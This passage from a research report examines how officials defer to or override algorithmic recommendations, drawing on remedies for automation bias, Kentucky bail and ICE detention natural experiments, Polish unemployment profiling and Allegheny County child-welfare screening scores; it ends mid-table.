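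Forming a view before seeing the machine's output takes a lot of time, because the person has to do the whole task first. Workers in Almog's study took about 21 seconds over the first answer, and another 10 when the AI disagreed. Halim, at ten minutes a file, would have to read Dora's forty pages before he saw "refuse", which is the work the software was supposed to save. An agency could limit the procedure to refusals or to a random sample of files, but then it would protect only those files. The procedure is even harder to apply to summaries, because Halim cannot form his own view first if the summary is all he reads.

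### Explanations

Explanations are supposed to show officials where an output might be wrong. *Trusting the Tool*, drawing on *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) and other works, reports that explanations can increase overreliance but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Spatola adds that users also need a real incentive to examine the output.

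In Dora's case, the explanation "Refused because the register lists an adult son at this address" identifies a fact that Halim can check, and he can resolve it with the landlord's letter. If the explanation is "20 percent, based on similar claims", he has nothing specific to check, so he will probably skip it or take it as a sign of quality.

Some explanations seem to increase overreliance. In a pilot study, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants followed wrong recommendations 62.0 percent of the time when they got no explanation. The rate was 62.5 percent when they saw which features had mattered and 70.9 percent when they saw the outcome that the system predicted. Individual differences were large, so the increase suggests a risk but doesn't reliably show its size.

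Reasons given with AI advice can also persuade people to follow it. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) tested moral decisions and found that AI advice without reasons had little influence. When the advice came with reasons, participants conformed to it about as often as to a human majority and were more satisfied with their answers. This matters more for drafted decisions than for scores, because a refusal letter consists largely of reasons. If the result carries over to administrative decisions, Halim may sign a well-argued letter that he would have questioned if the system had only recommended "refuse".

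Few such tests have involved officials. In the Dutch police experiment, explanations made no significant difference to serving officers' trust. How much time an explanation takes depends on whether it leads to a check. A one-sentence explanation takes seconds to read, but it saves time only if it replaces a longer search.

### Prompts and written reasons

Prompts are meant to interrupt routine approval. In a second experiment by Skitka, 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and half of them saw the simplest kind of prompt, the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the automated aid. They made as many errors as the others. The label appeared every time, so it gave no information about which instruction was wrong. Telling students beforehand that they *must* check every instruction did not significantly reduce their errors either.

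A requirement to give a written reason is harder to ignore, but its effect should depend on who has to write one. Halim must give one only when he departs from the output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by an AI system and were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. On that evidence, requiring a note only for overrides will leave more errors in place.

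A fairer rule would also require a reason for agreeing. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) uses this design with students who receive eight writing suggestions from a language model. One group of 65 has to justify every acceptance and rejection, while another group of 65 only has to choose. The comparison separates the effect of writing a reason from that of considering suggestions one at a time. Students revising a text have time to write reasons, but at two minutes a note, sixty files would take Halim two hours a day, and he might soon have a stock sentence for each outcome.

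### Planted errors

Airport security software sometimes inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag to test whether the screener notices it. An agency could similarly give officials invented claims with a wrong automated recommendation. These claims would keep officials alert and let the agency measure how many errors the officials catch, which it cannot learn from its override rate.

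The evidence for planting errors is indirect. Spatola found that people who used systems designed to give direct answers relied on them more over time, and then missed even obvious errors when the system went wrong. Planted errors might break that pattern by reminding people that the tool can fail. In Skitka's experiment, students who gave higher estimates of how often the aid was wrong made fewer errors of both kinds, but careful students may simply have noticed more of its failures. Neither study tested planted errors as a remedy, and none of the experiments here tested them on officials.

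In the model of checking set out earlier, with its starting values, Halim checks only if more than about 21 percent of outputs are wrong. The tool is wrong in three of his sixty files a day, so the city would have to add more than a dozen files with planted errors each day for error frequency alone to make him check. At ten minutes each, they would take at least two more hours. One or two a week would take little time, but they could work only if missing one had consequences for Halim, which would make catching errors more valuable to him. He might then hunt for the planted files, learn how invented claimants differ from real ones, and become less careful again with the rest. The agency would also have to make sure that no planted entry reached a real person's record.

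### Training

Training did better than the prompts in Skitka's second experiment. One group learned that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, what errors of omission and commission are, and how to avoid them. Students with this training made an average of 2.59 errors of commission out of six opportunities, compared with 3.84 among students who had been told only that they could check the aid. Training had no effect on errors of omission. Pairs of students made as many errors of each kind as students working alone, which is discouraging for agencies that rely on a second signature.

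The uneven result makes sense because an instruction on the screen can remind a trained student to check it, while an aid that shows nothing gives no reminder. A course might therefore help Halim question the output "refuse" but not notice the medical certificate that the program never flagged.

The warning that worked in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment was also about errors, and participants who verified more chose more suitable applicants. Both studies suggest telling officials how a tool fails, ideally with cases from their own office, instead of telling them to be careful. Training takes no time per file beyond the checks it encourages, but these experiments do not show how long its effect lasts, and Skitka's students still followed the wrong instruction more than two times in six.

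### Which remedies officials have tried

The evidence on serving officials is mostly missing. The times in the table are illustrative and use the figures for Halim's office.

| Remedy | Extra time for Halim | Who took part in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment first | About 10 minutes a file | Lay participants |
| Explanations | Seconds to read, more if he checks | Lay participants; serving and retired Dutch police officers |
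| "Verify" label | Almost none | Students |
| Written reason for every decision | About 2 minutes a file | Students |
| Planted errors | About 10 minutes for each planted file | Nobody in these experiments |
| Training or a warning about errors | One session, plus any checks it prompts | Students; participants in a hiring simulation |

It is hard to predict how results from studies of lay people would change in a public office. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Those four all used experts doing tasks from their own field. Several of the nine relied on online workers with no stake in the result, and the few that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker bias. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to review the recommendations properly.

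Officials might therefore need these remedies less than students do. But the experts in such studies had both a reason and the time to check, while Halim has the expertise but too little time, with sixty files a day.

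## Natural experiments: bail judges in Kentucky and immigration officers in the United States

A natural experiment is a change in the real world that sorts cases almost as randomly as a researcher would. Suppose a new law takes effect on a Wednesday. People arrested on Tuesday are much like those arrested on Wednesday, but judges decide their cases under different rules. If decisions change abruptly that day and nothing else happened at the same time, the law is the likely cause. Unlike in the surveys with teachers and drones, the officials have their usual workload, superiors and reputation to think about. But the researcher can't control what else changed and often can't see what information reached the official.

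Two American natural experiments concern recommendations about detention. In 2011 Kentucky began recommending that judges release most defendants without money bail. In 2017 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and detains people for deportation, stopped its software from recommending release.

### Bail over the telephone

In Kentucky, judges usually decide on bail by telephone. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival at the jail, a pretrial officer employed by the courts interviews him and calls a judge. The officer describes the charges and the alleged incident, and the judge decides within a few minutes. The defendant is not on the line, and no prosecutor has reviewed the case. Kentucky also bans commercial bail bonds, so a defendant who cannot raise the money cannot turn to a bond agent.

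In the period Albright studied, the risk tool was a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. A pending case added seven points, and an earlier failure to appear in court on a criminal charge added two. The officer added up the points, to a maximum of 24, but told the judge only the risk level: low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 and over).

On 8 June 2011, a new law, House Bill 463, changed these calls. Officers now had to mention the defendant's risk level, which had previously been optional. The law also recommended lenient bail (release without money) for defendants at low or moderate risk, but made no recommendation for those at high risk. About 90 percent of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but judges had been giving lenient bail to only 32 percent of all defendants. In more than half of all cases, the recommendation was therefore more lenient than what judges had been doing.

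Albright analysed about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, when the checklist and its cut-offs stayed the same. The law, which was about 150 pages long, also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. This alone could have changed which defendants came before the judges, so she left out the offences it affected.

### Two ways to isolate the recommendation

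To estimate the law's effect, Albright took the change in lenient bail after June 2011 for low- and moderate-risk defendants and subtracted the change for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It accounts for the possibility that judges were becoming more lenient anyway, perhaps because the jails were full, since a general change of that kind should also show up in decisions about high-risk defendants. By this measure the law raised the rate of lenient bail by about 15 percentage points from a starting rate of 31 percent, a relative increase of about 50 percent.

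The method assumes that without the law, both groups would have followed the same trend. Their trends matched before June 2011, but Albright had less than three months of data from before then because Kentucky had altered the checklist in March. The rate for high-risk defendants hardly moved when the law took effect, which is reassuring.

Her other method, difference-in-discontinuities, uses only defendants close to the cut-off. A defendant with 13 points is nearly as risky as one with 14, but after the law took effect, only the defendant with 13 got a recommendation. Judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to give lenient bail just below the cut-off than just above it.

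The recommendation accounts for only part of this gap. Judges also heard "moderate" for a defendant with 13 points and "high" for one with 14, and about 60 percent of defendants just above the cut-off had a felony conviction, compared with 40 percent just below. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap in lenient bail was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Only 16 percent of defendants with 14 points got lenient bail, so this is a rise of about 40 percent for marginal cases.

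For defendants with exactly 13 points, difference-in-differences gives a larger effect, 10.1 percentage points. The two estimates may not conflict, because the old gap of 6.5 percentage points comes from less than three months of decisions and is imprecise.

### Whether judges already used the risk levels

The law introduced the recommendation and also required officers to mention the risk level. If an officer had previously left the level out, the judge they phoned started receiving both the prediction and the recommendation in June 2011, and the estimates above combine the effects of the two.

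Nobody recorded what the officers said in each call, so Albright inferred how often they mentioned the level by looking at the boundary between 5 and 6 points. The level changes there from low to moderate, but the recommendation stays the same, so any jump in lenient bail should come from the level alone. The jump was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it, when every judge was supposed to hear the level. If officers had mentioned the level in only half their calls before the law, the earlier jump should have been about half as large as the later one. It was 80 percent as large, so Albright concludes that judges had used the levels in about 80 percent of cases before they had to.

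Newly heard levels can therefore explain part of the 6.2 points, but only through the other 20 percent of cases. Let *L* be the number of percentage points by which hearing "moderate" instead of "high" raises the chance of lenient bail. Then

effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.20 × *L*

*L* would be largest if the level caused all of the old gap of 6.5 points and felony convictions caused none of it. *L* would then be 6.5/0.80, or 8.1 points, so the recommendation's own effect is at least 6.2 − 0.20 × 8.1 = 4.6 points. On the base of 16 percent, an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points means the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by roughly 30 to 40 percent.

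The lower end of this range is less certain than it looks, because it depends on the 80 percent figure. If judges had used the levels in 60 percent of cases, the same formula would give a minimum effect of 1.9 points, and if they had used them in just over half of cases, the minimum would be zero. The 80 percent figure is a ratio of two estimates, one of them from the short period before the law. It also assumes that judges who had not been hearing the levels would react to them like those who had.

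In a second check that does not need the formula, Albright looked at defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk points, about 7 percent of the sample. A judge can tell that such a person is low-risk without a checklist, so hearing the risk level should make little difference. The rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

| Defendants | Starting rate of lenient bail | Rise, in percentage points | Relative rise |
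|---|---|---|---|
| All at low or moderate risk | 31% | 15 | About 50% |
| Near the cut-off at 14 points | 16% | 6.2 | About 40% |
| The same, recommendation alone | 16% | 4.6 to 6.2 | 30 to 40% |
| Misdemeanour charges and no risk points | 66% | 15 | 22% |

Together, the two checks make it unlikely that new information explains most of the effect. They do not show why a recommendation that added so little information would change a judge's mind.

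### Blame, obedience and effort

Judges became more lenient at every score from 0 to 13 and treated high-risk defendants much as before. Albright's model of blame predicts this pattern.

But she did not measure blame. Court records contain no complaints, newspaper stories or worries about re-election. The closest evidence she cites is a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in which judges made harsher decisions after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. Judges who react this way probably fear public scrutiny, but the study does not show that a recommendation reduces that fear.

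Obedience would explain the Kentucky results about as well. The recommendation came from a statute, and a judge may think it her duty to do what the legislature suggests, whether or not anyone would criticise her. The pattern across scores counts slightly against the blame theory. The use of lenient bail rose by 14.8 percentage points for defendants who scored zero and by 10.1 for those who scored 13. If judges were avoiding blame, one might expect the recommendation to matter least for defendants who scored zero, since they seldom cause the kind of trouble for which a judge is blamed. The figures could come from judges who had been extremely cautious, or from judges who simply followed the statute's suggestion in every case to which it applied.

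Judges needed only a few words to override the recommendation, so the effort is unlikely to explain the whole effect, though even that might bother a judge who had already taken many calls that evening.

The abstract of Albright's study on the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis website is more cautious about the mechanism than the abstract in her April 2025 paper. In the paper, she says the results are consistent with recommendations reducing judges' liability for mistakes. The website version refers only to recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions" and to effects through preferences. This wording still covers blame, but it could also cover effort and perhaps a sense of duty.

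The difference matters for other public bodies because, if judges were obeying a statute, the finding would apply poorly to Halim's office, where "refuse" comes from a program that no legislature has endorsed. In an earlier natural experiment, Bushway, Owens and Piehl, whose work Albright also cites, studied cases where somebody had miscalculated the sentence recommended under sentencing guidelines. Recommendations that were too high or too low by mistake still influenced the sentences. The judges could not have learned anything true about the offender from an arithmetical error, but they may have believed that they were following the guidelines, so that study doesn't settle the question either.

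### How the effect faded

*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018), which used data on more than a million criminal cases, found that the Kentucky law changed bail-setting considerably but led to only a small increase in releases before trial. This may be partly because a defendant who can afford money bail goes home either way, and lenient bail only lets him keep his money. A Kentucky judge can also reconsider bail when a defendant has not paid within 24 hours, so some people who initially got money bail would have left jail soon afterwards even without the law.

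Stevenson found that missed court dates and crime before trial both increased along with releases. In a simulation that Albright cites, by contrast, letting an algorithm make the bail decisions could cut the jail population by 42 percent without increasing crime. The simulated algorithm chose whom to release, whereas in Kentucky the state recommended releasing nearly everyone and each judge decided whether to agree.

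Stevenson reports that the change eroded as judges returned to their previous habits. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Albright's data end in June 2013, so she could not have seen most of this decline. Kentucky replaced the checklist with a different tool in July 2013, which may also have contributed to the decline.

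*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) reports similar behavior by judges in felony sentencing. Risk scores led to longer sentences for defendants with high scores and shorter ones for those with low scores, but judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

Both results count against Simoncini's claim that a machine tends to capture the decision over time, because the tools' influence in these courts weakened. Nobody has established why. Kentucky's judges may have become warier after more defendants missed their court dates, or they may have found that people blamed them for a bad release whatever the legislature had recommended. They may also have paid attention to the law for only a year or two. Overriding the recommendation was easy, so little stopped them from returning to old habits.

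Averages also don't show how much judges differ. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, a report on Kentucky and Virginia, found that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed risk assessments. Whether a recommendation helped a defendant therefore depended heavily on which judge answered the telephone.

### When the immigration tool stopped recommending release

ICE officers decide whether to detain people or release them while their immigration cases continue. Like bail judges, they consider danger to the public and the risk that the person will disappear. Since 2012, software called the Risk Classification Assessment has rated both risks and recommended what to do. An officer and a supervisor then decide whether to affirm or override the recommendation. In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) call the software the largest risk assessment tool in the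 country. They had to go to federal court to obtain its scoring rules.

The tool's own records, cited in a court declaration published by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU 2020), indicate that it stopped recommending release on bond (release in return for money) in about February 2015 and stopped recommending release altogether in about June 2017. Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* quotes a statement confirming that the release option had been removed. According to the same statement, the tool could still make recommendations on "bond eligibility". This is hard to reconcile with the records, unless the phrase meant something narrower than a recommendation to set a bond.

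Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, dates the change to 5 June 2017 and compares decisions shortly before and after it. Until then, the tool could recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor without a recommendation. Afterwards, it never recommended release and referred two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors, so it recommended detention for more than nine people in ten. Releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent.

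Officers overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before. The small size of this increase is the best evidence that the tool influenced them. The table shows why, with figures for 1,000 people in each period. The overall release rates and the fall in referrals follow Hausman, and the remaining numbers are invented to fit his description.

| Tool's output | People before | Released before | People after | Released after |
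|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 150 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Refer to supervisor | 270 | 27 | 90 | 9 |
| Detain | 580 | 13 | 910 | 41 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 50 |

The software change moved 330 people into the "detain" row. Under the old version, officials would have released 78 of them. If officials had kept making the same decisions, they would now be releasing 91 of the 910 people in that row, an override rate of 10 percent. The actual rate in the example rose from 2.2 percent to 4.5 percent. An official who judged each case independently would have overridden the new tool far more often than the old one, because the new tool recommended detention for people he used to release.

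### Why the cause is harder to isolate at ICE

In Kentucky, the prediction stayed the same when the recommendation was added. ICE changed the tool's flight-risk scores and its recommendations at the same time, and Hausman acknowledges that he cannot measure how much each change mattered. An officer who detained someone in July 2017 may have done so because the tool recommended detention or because it now showed a higher flight risk.

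The two cases also involve different changes in recommendations. Kentucky's judges went from having no recommendation to having a lenient one. At ICE, the recommendation changed from "release" to "detain" for some people and from a referral to "detain" for others. An officer who wanted to release somebody lost the protection from blame that a matching recommendation gave and, at the same time, had to go against a contrary one. The halving of releases combines these two effects, so it is not directly comparable with the 30 to 40 percent figure in Kentucky.

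Politics is another complication. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* (2020), a working paper that uses records obtained by the NYCLU, finds that officers began to depart from the tool's recommendations in February 2017, soon after President Trump's inauguration. According to the paper, their dissent led to the new version in June, which made a no-release policy official.

This does not overturn Hausman's finding, because a drift towards detention that began in February would have lowered releases gradually, not suddenly on 5 June. An order to staff on the same day as the software change would be a more serious problem, because its effect would be impossible to distinguish from the tool's. But the working paper does change how to interpret the result, because many officers seem to have wanted to detain more people before the tool recommended it. The update may have mattered most for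 officers who had continued to release people, and for cases that used to go to a supervisor.

### Supervisors and independent judges

Before June 2017, ICE officers overrode recommendations to release well over half the time but almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. Hausman knows of no court where judges have been so unwilling to override a recommendation to detain. In one study he cites, judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain. In Stevenson and Doleac's data, judges overrode 57 percent of recommendations to divert an offender from custody and 27 percent of recommendations against diversion.

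Hausman suggests that the officers' pattern may reflect their lack of independence. A Kentucky judge who disagrees with a recommendation says "flight risk" and ends the call, without having to persuade a supervisor. At ICE, a supervisor can reverse the officer's decision. After the tool stopped recommending release, supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered release, which offset part of the slight increase in officers' disagreement with the tool.

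The new software also made each release more noticeable to supervisors. In May 2017, an officer who released a person whom the tool classed as suitable for release was agreeing with it, and the supervisor had no particular reason to examine the decision closely. In July, the same release either departed from a recommendation to detain or was one of the few cases that the tool still referred to a supervisor. An officer who sees several of his releases reversed may stop proposing them. His later decisions would then look like agreement with the software, although he was anticipating his supervisor's response.

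This partly resembles the official described earlier, who expects to take all the blame and so can be moved by a recommendation only towards detention. But if recommendations to release had given officers no support at all, losing those recommendations should have mattered little, although the new recommendations to detain could have reduced releases by themselves. The override rates also do not reveal motives, because officers who thought detention was right in most cases, or believed it was the agency's policy, would have produced the same rates without fearing blame.

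ICE also changed its policy much less openly than Kentucky. Kentucky's legislature put its recommendation in a public statute, which a judge could cite and voters could oppose. ICE changed what its officers saw on their screens, and outsiders reconstructed the change from the agency's data. Hausman argues that policy changes made through software should be as transparent as any others. A city could make a similar change in Halim's office by removing "pay" from the list of possible recommendations, without amending any rule on housing benefit. Caseworkers would still be free to pay every claimant.

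### How overrides changed the tool

Officials at ICE also influenced the software. Evans and Koulish report that during the national rollout, the agency told supervisors they could override recommendations on the basis of existing local policies on detention and bond. Later changes to the scoring made overrides less frequent. For example, some characteristics that had counted as a low risk of danger became moderate risks. Evans and Koulish regard these changes as manipulation because they tied the recommendations to enforcement policy instead of risk.

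*The Human Factor* uses data on 1.4 million immigration cases from 2012 to 2016 to describe how the algorithm and its users repeatedly adapted to each other. ICE used 19 successive versions of the algorithm in that period. Officers and supervisors dissented from the recommendations, the agency edited the algorithm, and the edits changed its users' incentives.

Officials can often agree with such a tool without deferring to it. Suppose supervisors override "release" for 60 of every 100 people with an old, minor conviction and release the other 40. If programmers then change the recommendation for the whole group to "detain", supervisors will override it for at most 40, even if they judge every case as before. Researchers testing whether officials defer more over the years would see override rates fall and might conclude that deference had increased, unless they knew that the software had changed.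 The change may still affect the 40 people whom supervisors used to release, because each of those releases would now require an override.

### Missing assessments and unexplained releases

In June 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, published an audit that describes nearly the opposite problem. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* reports that officers did not carry out a risk assessment for 79,977 of 244,376 detained people in fiscal year 2023, or 33 percent, compared with 43 percent the year before.

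Completion rates differed greatly between field offices. New York and Newark completed every required assessment, while Houston completed 31 percent and Denver 25 percent. Officers in offices with low rates told the auditors that each office could "do things their way". Officers who never run the software disregard it more completely than those who override it, but the override rate covers only completed assessments and therefore leaves out a third of the people ICE detained that year.

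The auditors also examined cases in which ICE released people whom the tool had recommended detaining. In the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, ICE released 11,754 of 339,478 such people, about 3 percent. The tool had classed 328 of those released as a high risk to public safety and 11,608 as a high flight risk. In a sample of 266 of these releases, officers and supervisors had not sufficiently justified 190, or 71 percent.

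These findings fit Hausman's better than they first appear to. Officials still followed about 97 percent of recommendations to detain. And if most departures went through with little explanation, the burden of writing one cannot be why officers did not depart more often. Pressure from supervisors, agency policy or the officers' own views seem more likely reasons.

The sample consisted entirely of releases and excluded everyone detained in line with the recommendation, so it cannot show whether officials had better reasons for detaining people than for releasing them. A badly documented release may also have been the right decision, which only the facts of the case could show. The auditors were concerned about the release of people who might be dangerous, but the opposite mistake, needlessly detaining someone harmless, would not appear as an unexplained override.

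The audit attributed the inconsistency to a lack of oversight. The office that had supervised the assessments disbanded in January 2017, and ICE did not reassign the task, so no office was responsible for oversight when the tool stopped recommending release five months later.

ICE accepted the inspector general's two recommendations, which were to put an office in charge of the process and to write a formal policy on when officers must use the tool and how they should justify departing from it. It expected to finish by November 2024. The inspector general has since closed the recommendation on the policy, but an undated entry in its records still lists the one on an oversight office as open. The audit confirms that ICE was using the tool in the 2023 fiscal year, but it has no later figures to show how officers use it now.

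## Case records: what override rates show about officials' judgment

ICE officials departed from about 3 percent of recommendations to detain. Staff in Polish job centres departed even less often from software that sorted unemployed people into three groups between 2014 and 2019. *Time to Question if We Should*, by Delobelle, Scott and colleagues, reports that staff accepted the computed result in 99.4 percent of cases and describes the system as almost automated. It may have been, but the acceptance rate alone doesn't establish that. Override rates are easy to calculate from case records, but they don't show how often the software was wrong or whether officials changed the right cases.

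### The Polish interview and its three profiles

Before 2014, Polish law gave priority for job programmes to groups that anyone could recognise, such as people of a certain age or the long-term unemployed. The government replaced these groups with a category computed by software. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018) that policy-makers presented the software as objective, in contrast to the subjective judgment of staff.

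A counsellor interviewed each unemployed person using an on-screen form with 24 questions. The software filled in eight answers from existing records, including age, sex, education and length of unemployment. The counsellor asked the other 16 as open questions and then ticked the closest answer on a fixed list, which the ministry advised staff to keep hidden from the person. Each answer carried points, which the software used to calculate the person's "distance from labour market" and "job readiness" and to assign one of three profiles. The shares in the table come from Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed*.

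| Profile | Share of the unemployed | Help the person could apply for |
|---|---|---|
| I: best prospects | 2% | A limited range, including money to start a business |
| II: middling prospects | 65% | The widest range |
| III: worst prospects | 33% | No regular programmes, only special or outsourced ones where the local office had any |

Few offices had anything for profile III, so most people in it got no support. These people had no procedure for appealing against their profile, and some of the unemployed people whom Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska interviewed did not know they had a profile. If the software put somebody in the wrong group, the counsellor was most likely to correct it, which she could do by selecting a different profile and typing a reason.

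### Why staff rarely changed a profile

Counsellors changed the profile in 0.58 percent of cases and accepted it in the other 99.4 percent, according to ministry figures that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite. But 49.3 percent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so the overrides did not come from just a few of them.

Some counsellors were probably more willing to override profiles than others. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. By a rough calculation, if every counsellor had profiled that many people and been equally willing to override, each would have changed 1.4 profiles on average, and about three in four would have changed at least one. Only about half did, although uneven caseloads could also explain part of the gap.

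One deterrent was that counsellors had to give a written reason for changing a profile. Writing it took time, and the ministry could check it because the Polish software recorded every change. A warning highlighted in green on the screen reminded counsellors of this. They did not have to give a reason for accepting the profile. Simoncini's theory predicts that officials will follow the machine when, as here, they have to justify only disagreement.

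Counsellors had little time in any case. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question they had to ask. In 2015, 69 percent of interviews took four minutes or less. One understaffed office saw 60 to 70 people a day for about seven minutes each, so Halim's sixty files a day seems realistic.

AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* (2019) reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but also feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned an override. McLaughlin and Spiess's model includes this penalty for departing from advice. Unlike Albright, the Polish researchers could ask people about their motives, but the answers may not be reliable, because a counsellor who simply agreed with most profiles might prefer to blame her supervisor.

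*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) uses interviews, documents and statistics to examine why counsellors who were critical of the algorithm still hesitated to override it. The paper attributes their reluctance partly to an ambiguous policy accompanied by electronic surveillance, and partly to local managers and working conditions. Counsellors also differed in how they saw their responsibility for the decision. The policy was ambiguous because the ministry wanted an advisory tool that left the final decision to staff, but also wanted staff everywhere to decide in the same way.

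These reasons differ from those that psychologists usually study. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) observes in *How Context Matters* that earlier research concentrated on the mental limitations that make people rely too much on machines. In the Polish case she identifies four kinds of influence on staff: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. If she is right, a course on automation bias would have done little for a counsellor who already knew a profile was wrong. Delobelle and colleagues, citing other research on the Polish system, say that staff did accept profiles they knew to be wrong. Such acceptance is better evidence of undue influence than the 99.4 percent figure, but nobody has counted how often it happened.

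### What counsellors did before the result appeared

A counsellor who wanted a different profile did not have to override anything. She could choose the answers that would produce it.

She often had to choose anyway. The form listed 22 reasons why somebody might find it hard to take up work, but not homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person if she thought the only obstacle was the missing address, and a lack of job-seeking skills if she thought it was personal hygiene. Others asked further questions until they found a difficulty on the list, such as poor health. Some made sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the scoring suggested.

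Conditional answers caused similar trouble. People said they would commute for three hours a day, or move abroad, if the pay was good enough. The form had no box for conditions, so the counsellor decided whether such an answer counted as readiness to work. Counsellors also skipped questions when they thought they knew the answer. The 2022 article describes such workarounds as invisible, because staff got round the algorithm without openly correcting it.

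Suppose that counsellors chose answers with a particular profile in mind in 80 of 1,000 interviews (an invented figure, since nobody knows the real number) and openly changed the result in six others. Their judgment would have affected 86 profiles, but the recorded override rate would be 0.6 percent. The high acceptance rate is therefore compatible with a good deal of human influence. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that many staff treated the computer's result as final, others treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted.

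A counsellor who adjusts the answers may be helping somebody into profile II or giving up on a person she finds unpleasant. The person cannot see which boxes she ticks, and she does not have to give a reason, so this kind of discretion is harder to check than an open override. Open overrides did not always favour the person either. The ministry's training material told staff that they could change a profile when a person's attitude seemed to contradict his answers, which invited them to act on suspicion.

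### How the system ended

The system ended for reasons other than its low override rate. Panoptykon (2016), a Polish digital rights foundation, criticised it for secrecy and for criteria, such as disability and place of residence, that led to discrimination. The foundation went to court to obtain the scoring rules, which the ministry had refused to disclose. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and warned of discrimination, since single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in profile III.

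The Human Rights Commissioner raised the decisive objection, a formal one, by taking the case to the Constitutional Court and arguing that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the tool could use. The Court agreed in 2018, and the government then decided to abolish the profiles by December 2019.

By then the job centres had also become dissatisfied with the tool. In an official evaluation, 44 percent of them called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted it changed. Judging by the acceptance rate alone, the staff would have seemed content.

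### Six overrides in a thousand

An override rate of 0.6 percent means six overrides in 1,000 cases. If 50 of the computed results were wrong, staff corrected at most six of them, or 12 percent. If only six were wrong, staff may have corrected them all. In either case, staff may have corrected none, if they overrode only correct results.

| Wrong results per 1,000 | Most that six overrides could correct | Wrong results left afterwards |
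|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 0 to 12 |
| 50 | 12% | 44 to 56 |
| 200 | 3% | 194 to 206 |

A low override rate is therefore worrying only when we know that the tool is often wrong. A high rate can mean that officials are rejecting correct results. Suppose a tool gets 50 of 1,000 results wrong, and officials who choose between two outcomes override 300. Even if they correct all 50 errors, they also turn 250 correct results into mistakes.

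Poland's profiling algorithm was probably wrong more often than six times in 1,000. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, conclude that it did not meet basic methodological standards. The data about unemployed people were unreliable, and the designers misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of analysis. But the algorithm's errors are hard to count, because the designers had not properly defined what they were measuring, so there is no clear standard for a correct profile.

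The same caution applies to VioGén, the Spanish police system that estimates the risk of further violence to women who have reported a partner or former partner. Officers are reported to accept its risk level in about 95 percent of cases. This figure comes without a date or a count of cases, so it is weak evidence, and little can be concluded from the difference from Poland. Taken at face value, it would mean that officers override 50 risk levels in every 1,000. If 50 of those 1,000 levels were wrong, the overrides could have corrected all of them or none.

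A single rate also doesn't show whether officers raised or lowered the level. Fifty changes upwards would produce the same 95 percent as 50 changes downwards. The direction matters in police work because an officer who wrongly raises the level uses up protection that another woman may need, while one who wrongly lowers it may leave a woman in danger.

### A fault in the child-welfare scores

To judge officials' overrides, a researcher has to know which outputs were wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault made this possible.

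The county runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Call workers decide whether to send a report for investigation, and since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help. It uses public records to predict whether the authorities will later remove a child from home and whether somebody will report the child again. It converts each prediction into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the highest score for any child in the case. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the tool also marks the case as a "mandatory" investigation. The call worker can still decide against investigating, but only with a supervisor's approval.

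The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some of its inputs. Database queries had returned zeros where there should have been a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. They excluded calls in which the law required an investigation, because the worker had no choice. This left 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, a period that began before the tool's introduction.

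Among the reports for which the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, some scores were correct and others were too low, which allows a test of whether call workers follow the number blindly. If they do, they will send the same share of both groups for investigation.

| Reports | Sent for investigation |
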